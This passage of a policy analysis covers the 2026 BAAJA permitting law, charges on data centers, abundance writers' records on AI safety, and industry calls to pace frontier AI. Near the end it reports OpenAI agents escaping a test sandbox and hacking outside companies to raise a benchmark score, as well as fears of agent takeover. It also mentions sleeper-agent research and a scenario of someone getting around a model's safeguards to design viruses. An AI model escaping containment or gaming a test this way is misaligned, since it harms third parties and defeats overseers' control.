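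If Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central estimate of 74 GW in 2030 stands in for the whole decade, the extra charge is:

$35 billion ÷ 10 years ÷ 74 GW ≈ $47 million a year for each gigawatt

Over ten years that comes to about $470 million. If the cost of delay estimated by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is proportional to a data center's size, a 1 GW site loses about $450 million for each month of delay. A company would therefore roughly break even if BAAJA got its data center running a month earlier. The charge per gigawatt would be higher if the rules exempted many existing or smaller data centers, but even triple the charge would be worth paying to save four months.

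Transmission is only one of the costs that data centers impose on others. It is less clear whether FERC's new rules will change PJM's capacity auction, and they come too late for the one scheduled for 9 December 2026. Consumer advocates still have reason to keep asking for a separate auction for data centers.

The law has some benefits for the industry besides faster construction. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) points to provisions covering on-site power and assistance for communities with data centers. One section concerns access to electricity markets for "dispatchable" systems, power sources whose owners can turn them up or down on demand. A data center that can sell power from its own generators or batteries has another reason to install them.

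### A gas-powered site under the old and new rules

A hypothetical company wants to build a 1 GW data center on private farmland and run it on gas. It needs a county rezoning, turbines, a state air permit, a federal permit to fill some wetland, and an interstate pipeline to bring the gas. It also wants a grid connection for backup.

| What the company needs | Old rules | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
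| County rezoning | The county can refuse | The county can still refuse |
| Gas turbines | About two years for small ones, four or more for large ones | Same wait |
| State air permit | Up to a year for a decision | Little change |
| Permit to fill wetland | NEPA review and state water certification; six years to sue | Limited review time, narrower certification; 150 days to sue |
| Interstate pipeline | FERC review and state water certification | Narrower certification; NEPA cases go to one court |
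| Grid connection | The site may share the cost of upgrades with other customers | The site pays for upgrades that serve it |

Suppose that FERC takes 15 months to review the pipeline and the company takes nine months to build it. Under the old rules, a lawsuit over the wetland permit stops the work for another year:

15 + 9 + 12 = 36 months until gas arrives

Under BAAJA, if opponents miss the deadline or lose without stopping construction, gas arrives after 24 months. These numbers are invented, and the second case is a good outcome for the company rather than a likely one.

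If the company ordered large, efficient turbines that take 48 months to arrive, the data center opens after 48 months with or without BAAJA. If it paid more for small turbines that arrive after 24 months, the data center would otherwise have to wait for the pipeline, and BAAJA lets it open a year sooner. At the estimated cost of delay, that year is worth about $5.4 billion.

The law therefore helps most where a company has already dealt with the equipment shortage, and small on-site gas turbines are one of the main ways to do that. It doesn't help if the county refuses to rezone the site, as hundreds of local governments might have done by late 2026.

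### What the Rhodium Group expects

King and colleagues modeled the bill as the senators introduced it in September and compared it with continuing current policy. They project that under the bill, the average household would pay $50 to $78 less for electricity in 2040. The country would have 17 to 249 GW more clean power by then, and its annual greenhouse gas emissions would be 5 to 148 million metric tons lower. That reduction is about 0.1% to 2.5% of the roughly 6 billion tons the United States emits each year.

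The clean power range is very wide because the model depends on prices that nobody can predict well. NRDC lists the assumptions behind Rhodium's two outer cases:

| Assumption | Low-emissions case | High-emissions case |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Expensive | Cheap |
| Renewable energy | Cheap | Expensive |
| Economic growth | Standard forecast | High |
| Gas export terminals | Those already under construction | Also those that have permits |

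A new transmission line helps clean energy most when there is cheap wind and solar power to send along it. If gas is cheap and solar panels are expensive, utilities have less reason to build clean power even if the line exists. In all of the model's scenarios, companies build lines between regions nearly three times as fast as in the last decade or more. That would be a very large change, because the four slowest years for building high-voltage lines since at least 2010 were 2021 to 2024.

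A second Rhodium study, *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026), projects that households would save $41 to $66 in 2035. Residential prices would fall by 3% to 4% nationally, with reductions in at least 46 states. The study shows more clearly than the first where the savings come from. The transmission provisions alone would reduce bills by 1% to 2%. Much of the rest comes from making data centers pay more, which moves costs from households to technology companies without making electricity cheaper to produce.

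Charging data centers for transmission can't explain much of the total. Households use a bit over a third of the country's electricity. If they got 37% of the extra $3.5 billion a year, and about 140 million household accounts shared it, each would save:

$3.5 billion × 0.37 ÷ 140 million ≈ $9 a year

The larger savings in the model therefore depend on cheaper power and on data centers paying for the other costs they cause, so FERC's rules are very important.

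They also depend on how much of the new demand comes from data centers. Kolus and colleagues attribute 61% to 70% of the growth in electricity demand from 2025 to 2035 to data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figures imply a share of only about a third between 2024 and 2030. If the laboratory's figures are closer to the truth, households need protection from a smaller amount of data center costs, though better transmission would still help.

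Gas exports work against some of these benefits. King and colleagues expect BAAJA to raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8% to 15%, on top of the 76% to 145% growth already expected. In Kolus and colleagues' middle scenario, the extra exports temporarily raise gas prices in the 2030s and make electricity more expensive in some states. Even so, King and colleagues find lower total emissions in every case they modeled.

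NRDC objects that these models generally keep gas prices and electricity demand the same with and without BAAJA, although the law could make gas cheaper and encourage more data centers. It also objects that they attribute all the benefits of regional planning to BAAJA, when Order No. 1920 might have produced some of them anyway. Both objections are reasonable and suggest that the models overestimate how much the law would increase clean power and reduce emissions.

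NRDC's own pessimistic case combines BAAJA with lower gas prices, more demand from data centers and continued obstruction of renewable energy through 2028. NRDC acknowledges that the bill may not be fully responsible for these conditions. It did not model the same conditions without the bill, so its results can show how bad things might get with BAAJA but not how much the bill would contribute. NRDC agrees with the other modelers that transmission reform could modestly reduce emissions.

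### The argument over data centers

Within hours of the bill's release, its opponents were planning to link it to data centers, according to Heatmap, which cites a leaked transcript of one of their calls. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that published the *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), warned that the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout." Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, said the bill was really about data centers and their energy supply.

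Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) takes the opposite view, and the rest of its title denies that the bill favors data centers. Evergreen is a climate group, so environmental organizations were divided over the bill. Some supporters claimed that the bill wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap rejects that claim, and also the claim that the bill is purely a gift to the industry. The cost comparison above supports Heatmap's view. Data centers will pay more under the law, but a company whose project is waiting for a pipeline or a wetland permit could gain far more than it pays.

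The leaked transcript shows that the opponents' message was partly tactical, though that doesn't make it wrong. Supporters also had political reasons to emphasize electricity bills, because voters had punished politicians over rising bills a few weeks earlier.

### Was the law needed?

Ezra Klein argued for the bill in a November column. Abigail Dillen, the president of Earthjustice, answered him in The Watershed and cited the 2023 NEPA amendments and the *Seven County* ruling. These are the best evidence that NEPA in 2026 was no longer the law abundance writers had been complaining about. The amendments had already set deadlines for agencies, and the ruling had already required judges to defer to agencies. If those changes were working, Congress could have waited to see the results before it restricted lawsuits further.

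The strongest case for passing a law anyway concerns problems outside NEPA. Neither the amendments nor the ruling lets FERC approve a power line that a state opposes, stops officials from canceling a wind farm's permit, or makes a data center pay for a substation. A law that did only those three things might have won over more Democrats but would probably have lost Republicans, who wanted the changes to lawsuits and pipelines. Supporters who thought they could get no better deal were judging what could pass as much as what was good policy.

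### Local communities and gas customers

Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, and Mijin Cha, who teaches environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, criticize the bill in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (2026). They argue that it removes opportunities for people to influence where companies put data centers, and does nothing about noise, air pollution or water use. They also fear that the protection for permits would give presidents a lasting way to exempt data centers from environmental rules.

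The objection about local influence is right where a project needs a federal permit, because people now have less time to sue and can sue only if they commented first. But many data centers need no NEPA review, and voters' local fights in 2026 were mostly about zoning. BAAJA has no section on local zoning, so Wilmington's voters could still overturn a rezoning. People who live along the pipelines and power lines lose the most influence. They often live far from the data center and won't necessarily get cheaper electricity or tax revenue in return.

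Kircher and Cha also point out that the section protecting ratepayers applies only to electricity. A gas utility that extends a pipeline to a data center could still spread the cost among households that heat with gas. Those households could also pay more for the gas itself if data centers increase demand.

Kolus and colleagues find that more pipelines lower the delivered price of gas in most of their scenarios, which partly answers the second concern but not the first. The rule's omission of gas utilities matters because developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building on-site gas plants. A data center with no grid connection might owe little under the new electricity rules and still leave gas customers paying part of its costs. Congress could extend the rule to gas utilities, or state regulators could address the problem in the rates they approve.

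### No conditions on AI security or safety

The revised text the sponsors filed has more than 80 sections, and none of their headings concerns the security of AI models, tests for dangerous abilities or the reporting of AI incidents. LegiList's summary of the version the Senate passed doesn't mention any such condition either. It refers to data centers only as large users of electricity, for which FERC must write rules to protect other customers.

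The law differs from the Institute for Progress's Special Compute Zones, which would have given companies faster permits only if they protected their models from foreign governments. Developers can use BAAJA's shorter reviews whether or not they guard their model weights. Its closest equivalent to the institute's condition is a requirement that data centers pay more toward the grid, which protects ratepayers but does not affect frontier risk.

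The sponsors had a practical reason to leave security out. The institute's plan applied to a few very large computing clusters, while BAAJA covers highways, broadband, dams and wind farms, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The committees that wrote it deal with energy and the environment. But the sponsors singled out data centers to charge them for electricity, so they could also have added a security requirement for the largest ones.

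Companies now have many of the permitting benefits in a statute that only Congress can repeal, so a president will have less to offer them in exchange for security. The most obvious remaining incentive is federal land, which the government can still lease with conditions, as Biden tried to do.

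## 2023 to 2026: What abundance advocates said and did about AI safety

BAAJA, which abundance groups campaigned for, made it easier to build for AI and set no conditions about AI safety. This could be an example of crowding out, in which attention or political effort spent on AI's energy needs leaves less for frontier risk. The law alone can't show whether that happened, because its supporters may never have had the option of a safety condition. It is better to compare what abundance advocates said and did about AI safety before and after they took up data centers.

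People who debate AI often accuse one another of distracting from more important problems. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Klein said that people who study biased algorithms often see talk of superintelligence as hype that directs money to a few companies. People who fear superintelligence reply that bias is a small problem compared with human extinction. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the fight over data centers hides the growing power of AI companies. If so, campaigns against data centers, like campaigns for them, can draw attention away from other AI issues.

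### What would count as evidence

If writing about energy crowds out writing about frontier risk, the same people should write less about frontier risk as they write more about power plants. The relevant measure is the amount they write about frontier risk, because its share of their work on AI can fall even as the amount rises. Suppose a columnist wrote five articles about AI in 2023, four of them on frontier risk, and 40 in 2026, ten of them on frontier risk. The share fell from 80% to 25%, but the columnist wrote two and a half times as many articles on frontier risk.

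Opposition to safety rules would also be evidence for the crowding-out claim, especially if it came from people who once supported such rules. Opposition to a single bill is weak evidence, since someone can want safety rules and still think that bill is badly written. An objection that a rule would slow down data centers is much stronger evidence than an objection about free speech or the limits of state law.

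The most direct evidence would be a bargain in which a group gave up a safety condition to get faster building. Proving such a bargain would require showing that the group could realistically have obtained the condition and chose not to insist on it.

A group's silence on AI safety proves little if its work lies elsewhere. A housing organization that never mentions AI has not neglected frontier risk. Silence means more when it comes from a group that works on AI policy, or from a writer who used to discuss the danger and stopped.

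### Ezra Klein

Klein was worried about the risks from frontier AI two years before *Abundance* came out. *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI expert saw a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI, leading to extinction or something similarly bad. Klein concludes that society must either adapt much faster or make an "enforceable decision" to slow the technology down, and that even doing both may not be enough.

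Later that year he told Wiblin that a campaign only to slow AI down would probably lose. He preferred to make developers meet a standard before they could release a model. For example, Congress could require them to explain how their systems reach an answer. Nobody knew how to do that, so the rule would slow developers until they learned how.

Klein also suggested making developers liable for harm they should have predicted or tested for. He compared this to the law on household goods, under which a microwave's maker is responsible if bad manufacturing makes it explode, but not if someone hits another person with it. He was less sure about independent audits, because he doubted that auditors understood the models well enough and feared that a passed audit would give false comfort.

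Klein's comparison with nuclear power is awkward for an abundance writer. He told Wiblin that the country does not let anyone build a reactor by cutting corners, but conceded that it can hardly build one at all. In *Abundance*, he and Thompson blame the federal government for weighing nuclear risks badly. One can consistently want careful rules for AI and better rules for reactors, but a supporter of Klein's release standard would need to explain why it wouldn't become, like nuclear licensing, a standard that hardly anyone can afford to meet.

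He stayed interested in the subject after writing the book. On 4 March 2025, two weeks before it came out, he released a podcast episode with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, about how little the government had prepared for AI that can match people at most mental work. In October 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

His emphasis did change. According to an automated summary by StationLM, in a December 2025 interview Klein put AI's near-term effects on society ahead of extinction and favored policy in small steps. Klein, in *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms*, a column from May 2026, complains that the policy conversation so far "has focused on preventing harms to the public." New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), which reprints an AI-written summary of the column,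 lists what he wants added:

- a publicly controlled model about as capable as the best private ones
- cheap computing for universities and public agencies
- guaranteed government purchases of AI solutions to public problems
- help for people dealing with government services
- new public datasets, like the one on protein structures that made some of AI's biggest scientific successes possible

Klein comes close to reversing the crowding-out argument, because he thinks fear of AI has left too little room for asking what the public should get from it. If lawmakers took his advice, they might spend less time on safety, but they would devote that time more to public computing and data than to power plants. In October 2026 he was still asking what kind of technology AI is. In *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, Klein (2026) interviews the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI resembles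 earlier revolutionary technologies and is not a kind of alien mind.

He expressed his position on data centers most clearly, though indirectly, in the November 2026 column in favor of BAAJA. He does not seem to have withdrawn his 2023 support for release standards, or to have repeated it in 2026.

### Derek Thompson

Thompson has said less about frontier risk. The opening of *Abundance* warned about inequality but not about frontier risk. By April 2026, he was describing a mood of "paranoid caution" at AI companies, after Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too good at hacking to release to the public (Thompson, 2026). The same article describes a second change, from too few customers to too little computing power, so in this article, at least, he paid attention to the danger as well as the shortage.

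In another 2026 article, Thompson argues that most disputes over AI policy stem from disagreement about whether AI is a "normal" technology. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. This explains well why people who agree about permits can disagree about safety rules. Someone who expects AI to be like cars will want something like seat belts and traffic law, mostly after problems appear. As far as his public writing shows, Thompson has neither backed nor opposed a binding rule.

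### Matthew Yglesias

In April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Yglesias recommended the *Terminator* films as an introduction to the problem of designing a superintelligent machine that doesn't cause a catastrophe. He wrote in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter Slow Boring, that the useful part of the story is the military computer that starts a nuclear war, not the android with a shotgun. He thought an American ban on AI research would only give China the lead, so the United States needed a research program to make such systems safe.

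He opposed a ban because of military competition, not energy, and he gave this reason years before most abundance writers were discussing data centers.

In January 2026 a reader asked how AI could threaten humanity if nobody gave it nuclear weapons. Yglesias (2026), in *Why A.I. might kill us*, begins his answer by noting that people have pushed intelligent animals like chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants toward extinction. People mostly had no wish to hurt them, but human projects got in the animals' way and they could not fight back. A month later he had trouble writing about anything else. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, quotes Yglesias's complaint that it is difficult to write anything good while uncertain how much AI will soon change. DeLong, an economist, sees no evidence that AI is causing such a rapid upheaval.

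Yglesias is also one of the strongest defenders of data centers. In another 2026 Slow Boring article, he calls most of the case against them "massively overblown" but accepts that they raise carbon emissions. He imagines a "National Cancer Shield" that would prevent all cancer in the United States and use 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. He argues that the country should obviously build the power plants for it, even if some burn gas, and that AI is also economically useful enough to justify more emissions than before. Because the damage from emissions falls heavily on poor people in hot countries, he would make data centers pay a carbon tax. He writes that voters dislike carbon taxes, but that consumers would not see a price for this one and it would fall on an industry voters also dislike.

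Yglesias's cancer shield example leaves out frontier risk. The shield has a known benefit and one known side effect, whereas Yglesias himself thinks AI might kill people on a very large scale. A tax that covers only carbon would not account for what could be the greater harm. Of all his work, this article comes closest to fitting the crowding-out claim, but he wrote his article about chimpanzees in the same year.

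In September, Yglesias (2026) defended people with safety concerns against the label "doomer" in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He says they believe that AI will transform the world and that this brings a real chance of extinction. The first belief matters more to an investor, which is why some of them told him to buy Nvidia shares. When a reader asked about slowing AI through an international agreement, Yglesias explicitly set governance aside and answered the economic question, arguing that the workers and materials now going into data centers would not sit idle without them. That weakens a common argument against slowing down, but it isn't a position on safety rules. An earlier Slow Boring article attributes the decline in house fires as a problem to government-created fire departments and building codes, but Yglesias has not said which AI rules would be the equivalent.

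### Noah Smith

Noah Smith became much more worried while writing about AI's economic benefits. In an earlier post in his newsletter, Noahpinion, he argued that being too afraid of extinction to invent anything was a poor way for an intelligent species to spend its time. In 2023 he wrote that language models would not destroy humanity, since all they could do was talk to people.

Smith changed his mind in February 2026. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion, he writes that he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, so a model that can write can also act. He is most afraid that a terrorist will get around an AI model's safeguards and have it design 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as COVID and deadly to 90% of the people it infects. The terrorist would then have the model hack into automated laboratories to make and release them. Smith says he doesn't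 know whether this is possible, but he expects competition to push people out of laboratory work anyway, because full automation is faster. He worries less about robot armies or about AI shutting down the software in farm machinery, which people could probably ask a different company's AI to repair.

Noahpinion's August 2026 article about data centers is best known for warning that a ban would damage the economy, but in it he also supports limiting AI's use of physical resources in the long run. His argument starts from opportunity cost. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1,000 designing drugs or $100 keeping a company's books. While computing is scarce, its owner will use it for drugs and pay a person to keep the books, even if AI is better at both. But if the owner can get more computing by buying more electricity, AI can do both jobs. AI companies could then bid up the price of energy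 until many people can't afford fuel or food.

Smith compares this to what happened to horses. They could still pull things after cars arrived, but the land and labor needed to keep them had become more valuable for other uses. He suggests sharing AI's income or reserving some resources for people. This danger is economic, not a frontier risk, but his reasoning shows that thinking about AI's energy use can lead someone toward limits on AI.

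By November, Smith was questioning whether people should focus on slowing AI to stop it from rapidly improving itself (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). This doubt is compatible with concern about safety, since a terrorist with a very capable model could cause a disaster without an intelligence explosion. He discussed policy in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who titled the closing part "People Need to Be More Scared." Smith does not appear to have endorsed or opposed a particular binding rule.

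### Four organizations

The Institute for Progress has worked on energy and AI security together since 2024. Its proposed Special Compute Zones would have required companies to have strong protection against theft. In August 2025 it published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed projects. One would use AI to rewrite old software that hackers can easily exploit, another would develop defenses against the most capable governments, and a third would look for "sleeper agents," models that behave well until a hidden trigger makes them act differently. These research and engineering projects would not restrict what developers may release.

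The institute also came closest to making the kind of bargain that would support the crowding-out claim. After Trump's July 2025 order offered faster permits without the security conditions it had proposed, the institute kept campaigning for permitting reform and praised BAAJA, which also lacks those conditions. But it did not control what Trump or the Senate wrote, and BAAJA covers far more than AI. Nobody seems to have offered the institute a version of BAAJA with security rules, so although it accepted faster permitting without them, it does not appear to have traded them away.

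Scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation take frontier AI risk seriously but support only some regulation. In a 2024 list of 95 theses on AI, the foundation's economist Samuel Hammond wrote that government oversight of the leading AI companies is prudent, but that most proposed AI regulations are badly designed or premature. Dean Ball joined the foundation in 2025 after helping to write Trump's AI Action Plan. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), Ball and a co-author from the other party say that AI poses immediate dangers to national security and that Washington lacks urgency.

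A 2025 Lawfare article criticizes writers like Ball for opposing actual AI safety bills while agreeing that AI could cause large disasters and that narrow rules are needed to prevent them. Its examples include his commentary against SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, and an article he co-wrote calling for federal law to override all state AI regulation. The criticism is partly fair, because someone can support rules in theory without ever supporting a bill. But Ball later supported SB 53, the narrower California law that followed. His earlier objection, which had little to do with electricity, was that early rules lock in mistakes while nobody yet knows what the technology will look like.

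The Niskanen Center has done much more on housing and transmission than on AI. Its silence on frontier rules probably reflects specialization.

The Abundance Institute opposes safety rules most clearly of the four. But Chilson and Smith object to regulating developers because they view AI models as general-purpose software, so their objection would still apply if AI used very little electricity.

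### Politicians who wanted both

State Senator Scott Wiener of California has written some of the country's best-known housing laws and some of its best-known AI safety bills. SB 35, from 2017, made cities that had fallen behind on housing approve many apartment projects without the usual discretionary review. SB 79, from 2025, allows taller apartment buildings near train stations and busy bus stops. In between, he wrote SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

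Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier AI to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In June, Newsom had exempted many urban apartment buildings from California's environmental review law, and he signed the housing bill SB 79 less than two weeks after SB 53. He had vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out large models instead of risky uses. His decision to sign SB 53 shows that one veto is poor evidence of opposition to safety rules in general.

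The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that New York has a similar law and that legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois are considering them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025 after negotiating changes. She has also supported a new nuclear plant and faster environmental reviews for housing, but she has paused state permits for data centers.

Republicans in Congress want to override such laws. Wiener compared the effort to *Night of the Living Dead*, telling The New Republic that "it keeps coming back." Some Democrats who want more building have also supported an override. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed laws allowing more apartments near public transport, backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. He may have been thinking mainly of Colorado's own AI law, which was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, but the moratorium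 would also have blocked state rules on frontier risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Senator Josh Hawley has the opposite combination of views. He voted against BAAJA, and in 2025 he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law requiring developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation program before releasing them.

Congress also had an AI safety bill to consider in 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent months negotiating. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill. Transformer covered it in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. BAAJA passed that year with a large lobbying coalition behind it. One of the best tests of abundance groups' priorities would be whether they did anything comparable for the safety bill, but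 none of the four organizations has an easily found public position on it.

### The positions compared

In the last column, "no public position found" refers to binding rules on frontier risk, not to AI policy in general.

| Person or organization | Frontier risk | Building and data centers | Binding safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Klein | Very worried in 2023; by 2026 wants more attention to public benefits | Supported BAAJA | Favored release standards and liability in 2023; no newer position found |
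| Derek Thompson | Little in the 2025 book; discusses dangerous models in 2026 | Wants more clean power; describes a shortage of computing | No public position found |
| Matthew Yglesias | Took it seriously in 2022 and 2026 | Defends data centers, with a carbon tax | Opposed a US-only ban on AI research in 2022; no newer position found |
| Noah Smith | Mostly unworried in 2023; very worried about engineered viruses in 2026 | Opposes bans now; favors resource limits in the long run | No public position found |
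| Institute for Progress | Works on security and safety research | Supports faster permits and BAAJA | Supported security conditions for federal help; no position found on rules for all developers |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Its scholars take it seriously | Supports permitting reform | Scholars favor some oversight; Ball opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 |
| Niskanen Center | Not a main subject | Works on housing and transmission | No public position found |
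| Abundance Institute | Prefers to regulate harmful uses | Supports every source of energy | Opposes rules on developers |
| Scott Wiener | A main cause | Wrote major housing laws | Wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Gavin Newsom | Accepts a need for state rules | Signed housing and environmental review reforms | Vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 |
| Kathy Hochul | Accepts a need for state rules | Supports housing and nuclear power; paused data center permits | Signed New York's law |
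| Jared Polis | Not a main subject | Supports more housing | Backed a moratorium on state AI laws |
| Josh Hawley | A main cause | Voted against BAAJA | Proposed mandatory federal evaluations |

Abundance advocates who support building have taken every position on safety rules, from writing them to trying to block them. The columnists most often express concern about the danger but currently take no position on what the law should require. A columnist who can explain why AI might kill people but endorses no rule gives legislators little help. This is not evidence that energy is the reason they take no position, since Thompson, Yglesias and Smith have no clear earlier record of endorsing binding rules that they could have retreated from.

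### Who pays for abundance and AI safety

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds both causes. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. A month later it announced the $120 million abundance and growth fund, to be spent over three years:

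$120 million ÷ 3 years = $40 million a year

A year of the abundance fund was therefore worth about as much as that one call for safety research. Some of the fund's money came from outside donors, including Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, so only part of it could otherwise have gone to AI safety. The announcements alone suggest that the foundation was expanding its work on both abundance and AI safety. The fund would have literally crowded out safety work if it had caused the foundation's safety grants to fall after March 2025.

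Critics have accused Open Philanthropy of opposite things. Stancil, who wants to phase out fossil fuels, saw its abundance fund as help for Trump's energy policy. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices, which critics thought drew lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms. People in the technology industry complain that the foundation spreads exaggerated fear, and note that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which might benefit if safety rules burden its smaller competitors. These are reasonable reasons to suspect the foundation's motives, but it would be strange for it to keep funding safety work if it wanted energy to displace safety.

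Technology companies and executives have funded the movement's housing wing for years. In 2018 Stripe gave $1 million to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more homes and has supported several of Wiener's housing bills. Wiener later wrote SB 1047, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and much of the industry fought. The example shows that industry money for housing doesn't necessarily keep the recipient's political allies quiet about AI. But Stripe doesn't develop frontier AI, so the example is weak evidence of what an AI company might expect in return for a donation.

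AI investors with enough money to oppose safety rules directly have little need to do it through a think tank that writes about transmission lines. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress.

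### Whether energy changed anyone's mind

The writers' records count against the simple claim that debate over data centers crowded out concern about AI safety. As data centers became a major political issue, Smith grew more afraid of AI, Yglesias kept writing about extinction, and Klein kept interviewing people about it. But AI models also improved enormously over the same period, which gave everyone more reason to write about both danger and electricity. Without the dispute over data centers, these writers might have written even more about safety. A few prominent articles from each can't rule that out, and a full count of their work by subject would only partly help, because it couldn't show what they would have written without the dispute.

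For people who oppose safety rules, timing and stated reasons are more informative. Yglesias made his argument about China before the energy debate, Ball objected that legislation was premature, and Chilson and Smith's objections follow from their view of software. But people can have motives they don't state. Someone who wants AI to grow quickly may favor power plants and oppose safety rules for that reason, without either position causing the other.

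California and New York both adopted AI safety laws while their leaders were making it easier to build homes, so legislatures can do both. But both are large, wealthy states under Democratic control, and their housing reforms did not need votes from opponents of AI regulation. BAAJA, a permitting bill in Congress, needed Republican support. Adding a safety rule might have lost it some of those votes, or its supporters might have avoided the subject without checking whether it would lose votes. The staff who drafted the bill and the lobbyists who worked on it could say which.

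## 2026: Whether faster building conflicts with slowing frontier AI

Faster permits and AI safety rules might work against each other, even though a person can support both. Developers need computing power, and therefore electricity, to train better models, so a country that builds power plants faster may get dangerous models sooner. This became a practical problem in the second half of 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies asked for slower progress while their companies built data centers as fast as they could.

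### The calls to slow down

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment. The agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

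A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (the use of AI to build better AI). They wanted the government to be able to slow AI down but did not ask it to do so immediately. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The number of signers later passed 1,300. According to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI supported the letter as a company.

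Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

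On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

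Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, though they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

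These companies still wanted far more computing power. OpenAI had announced plans for at least 30 GW of data centers, and Anthropic had argued in 2025 that American AI would need 50 GW by 2028. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. He thinks the industry should not police itself. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to want a law rather than promises, but it doesn't show that the company's account of the danger is wrong.

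### How abundance writers responded

The Institute for Progress gave the abundance movement's most detailed response in a report with 23 recommendations. It proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research. The institute also wants Congress to require transparency about these risks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These rules would bind developers whether or not they wanted federal help, unlike the security conditions in the institute's proposed Special Compute Zones.

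The same report recommends that Congress speed up construction of power plants, transmission lines and data centers. The institute opposes moratoriums and worries that a frightened public will demand them if the government has prepared nothing better.

Noah Smith published *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, a shorter version of the institute's argument by Fist and Khan. In his introduction, Smith says he sees a "substantial chance" that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two, but that he has not yet joined the debate on pacing. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation signed the letter. According to a comment quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball and most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace that is still much faster than today's.

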